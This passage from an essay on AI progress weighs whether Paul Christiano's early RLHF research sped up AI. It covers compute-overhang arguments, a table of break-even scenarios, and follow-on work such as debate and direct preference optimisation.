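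Christiano thought later years were worth more because researchers could then study the dangerous behaviour directly, and because governments and companies would take the risk more seriously. If only a tenth of the lost time were regained, a later year would have to be worth ten times as much as an earlier one to make up for the loss. He thought most safety work done so far was at most a tenth as valuable as work closer to the danger, although he didn't think the gap in average value was that large.

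The commenter from OpenAI said that closing an overhang early would clearly be good if somebody would almost certainly close it eventually and closing it early led to no further progress. In an imagined case that meets both conditions exactly, powerful AI is ten years away, somebody presses a button that produces five years of research at once, and research then stops for five years before resuming on its old course. Powerful AI still arrives in ten years, but people can spend the first five studying systems they would otherwise not have had until year five. The pause makes premise 4 true in this case. At the other extreme, if an overhang were the only thing separating the field from powerful AI, closing it some years early would bring powerful AI forward by the same number of years.

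| What happens after a one-year gain | Powerful AI arrives | Extra time with advanced systems | Value of a later year needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else slows down | 1 year sooner | none | no value is enough |
| Christiano's guess | 6 months sooner | 6 months | twice an earlier year |
| A pause of equal length | on the same date | 1 year | the same as an earlier year |

RLHF comes close to meeting the first condition but not the second. Christiano argued that holding back RLHF was an especially poor way to slow AI down, because the idea is fairly obvious and needs no long preparation, so companies would have caught up quickly when they wanted to. But ChatGPT drew in investment and gave researchers more time to work with capable models, both of which could lead to further progress. The growing-field model gives some support to the idea that lost time is recovered later,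 because in that model an early idea brings the plateau forward by less than it does the levels before it.

Other evidence is less favourable to Christiano's argument, which implies that progress should slow down after a jump. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies trends in technology, described preliminary work on past advances in AI and other fields, in which large advances did not seem to change the percentage rate of progress afterwards. There was little data, nobody had done careful statistics on it, and most of the trends were still exponential. The researcher's best guess was nevertheless that Christiano was right, and that advances are drawn from something like a limited pool without replacement.

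*Against "argument from overhang risk"* makes a broader objection to people who oppose a pause in AI development. A slowdown gains time directly, while a later rebound is a side effect. The side effect can be larger, but anyone who says so should have to show it for the case at hand. Christiano's figures are consistent with this, because in them the overhang gives back only half of the lost time.

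He also did not use the argument to recommend speeding up AI in 2023. He thought faster progress had probably gone from good to bad around the time of GPT-3 and was probably harmful by 2023, though less than people assumed. Conjecture agreed that there had been a turning point but placed it around GPT-2.

### What RLHF led to

Christiano wanted RLHF early because of what might follow from it, so the case bears directly on premise 3. Several more ambitious safety proposals use the same ingredients as RLHF. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge evaluate their answers. RLHF also led to ideas outside safety, such as direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's preferences without the reinforcement learning step. Interconnects covered it for much of late 2023. RLHF clearly made other ideas easier to find, but that raises the ceiling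 only if nobody else would have developed RLHF.

Christiano found one argument against his early work more convincing than the rest. In a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that most of the follow-up work had not gone well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. So researchers could have worked on something else and waited for others to develop RLHF. On this account, model size determined when the follow-ups came, as premise 4 requires, and developing RLHF early sped them up by much less than it sped up RLHF itself. That would reduce both the safety benefit of the early work and its harm.

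The case does not test premise 1, because nobody in the dispute argued that the stock of ideas would run out before AI became dangerous, and none of the estimates in days or weeks depends on whether it does. It is also unclear how much RLHF would raise a ceiling. RLHF does not make a model better at predicting text, so it hardly counts as progress on the usual measures of training efficiency. Christiano thought it mostly made AI more useful and did not add the abilities that make AI dangerous. Habryka did not need to dispute this, since an AI that people will pay for attracts the money to build a more capable one.
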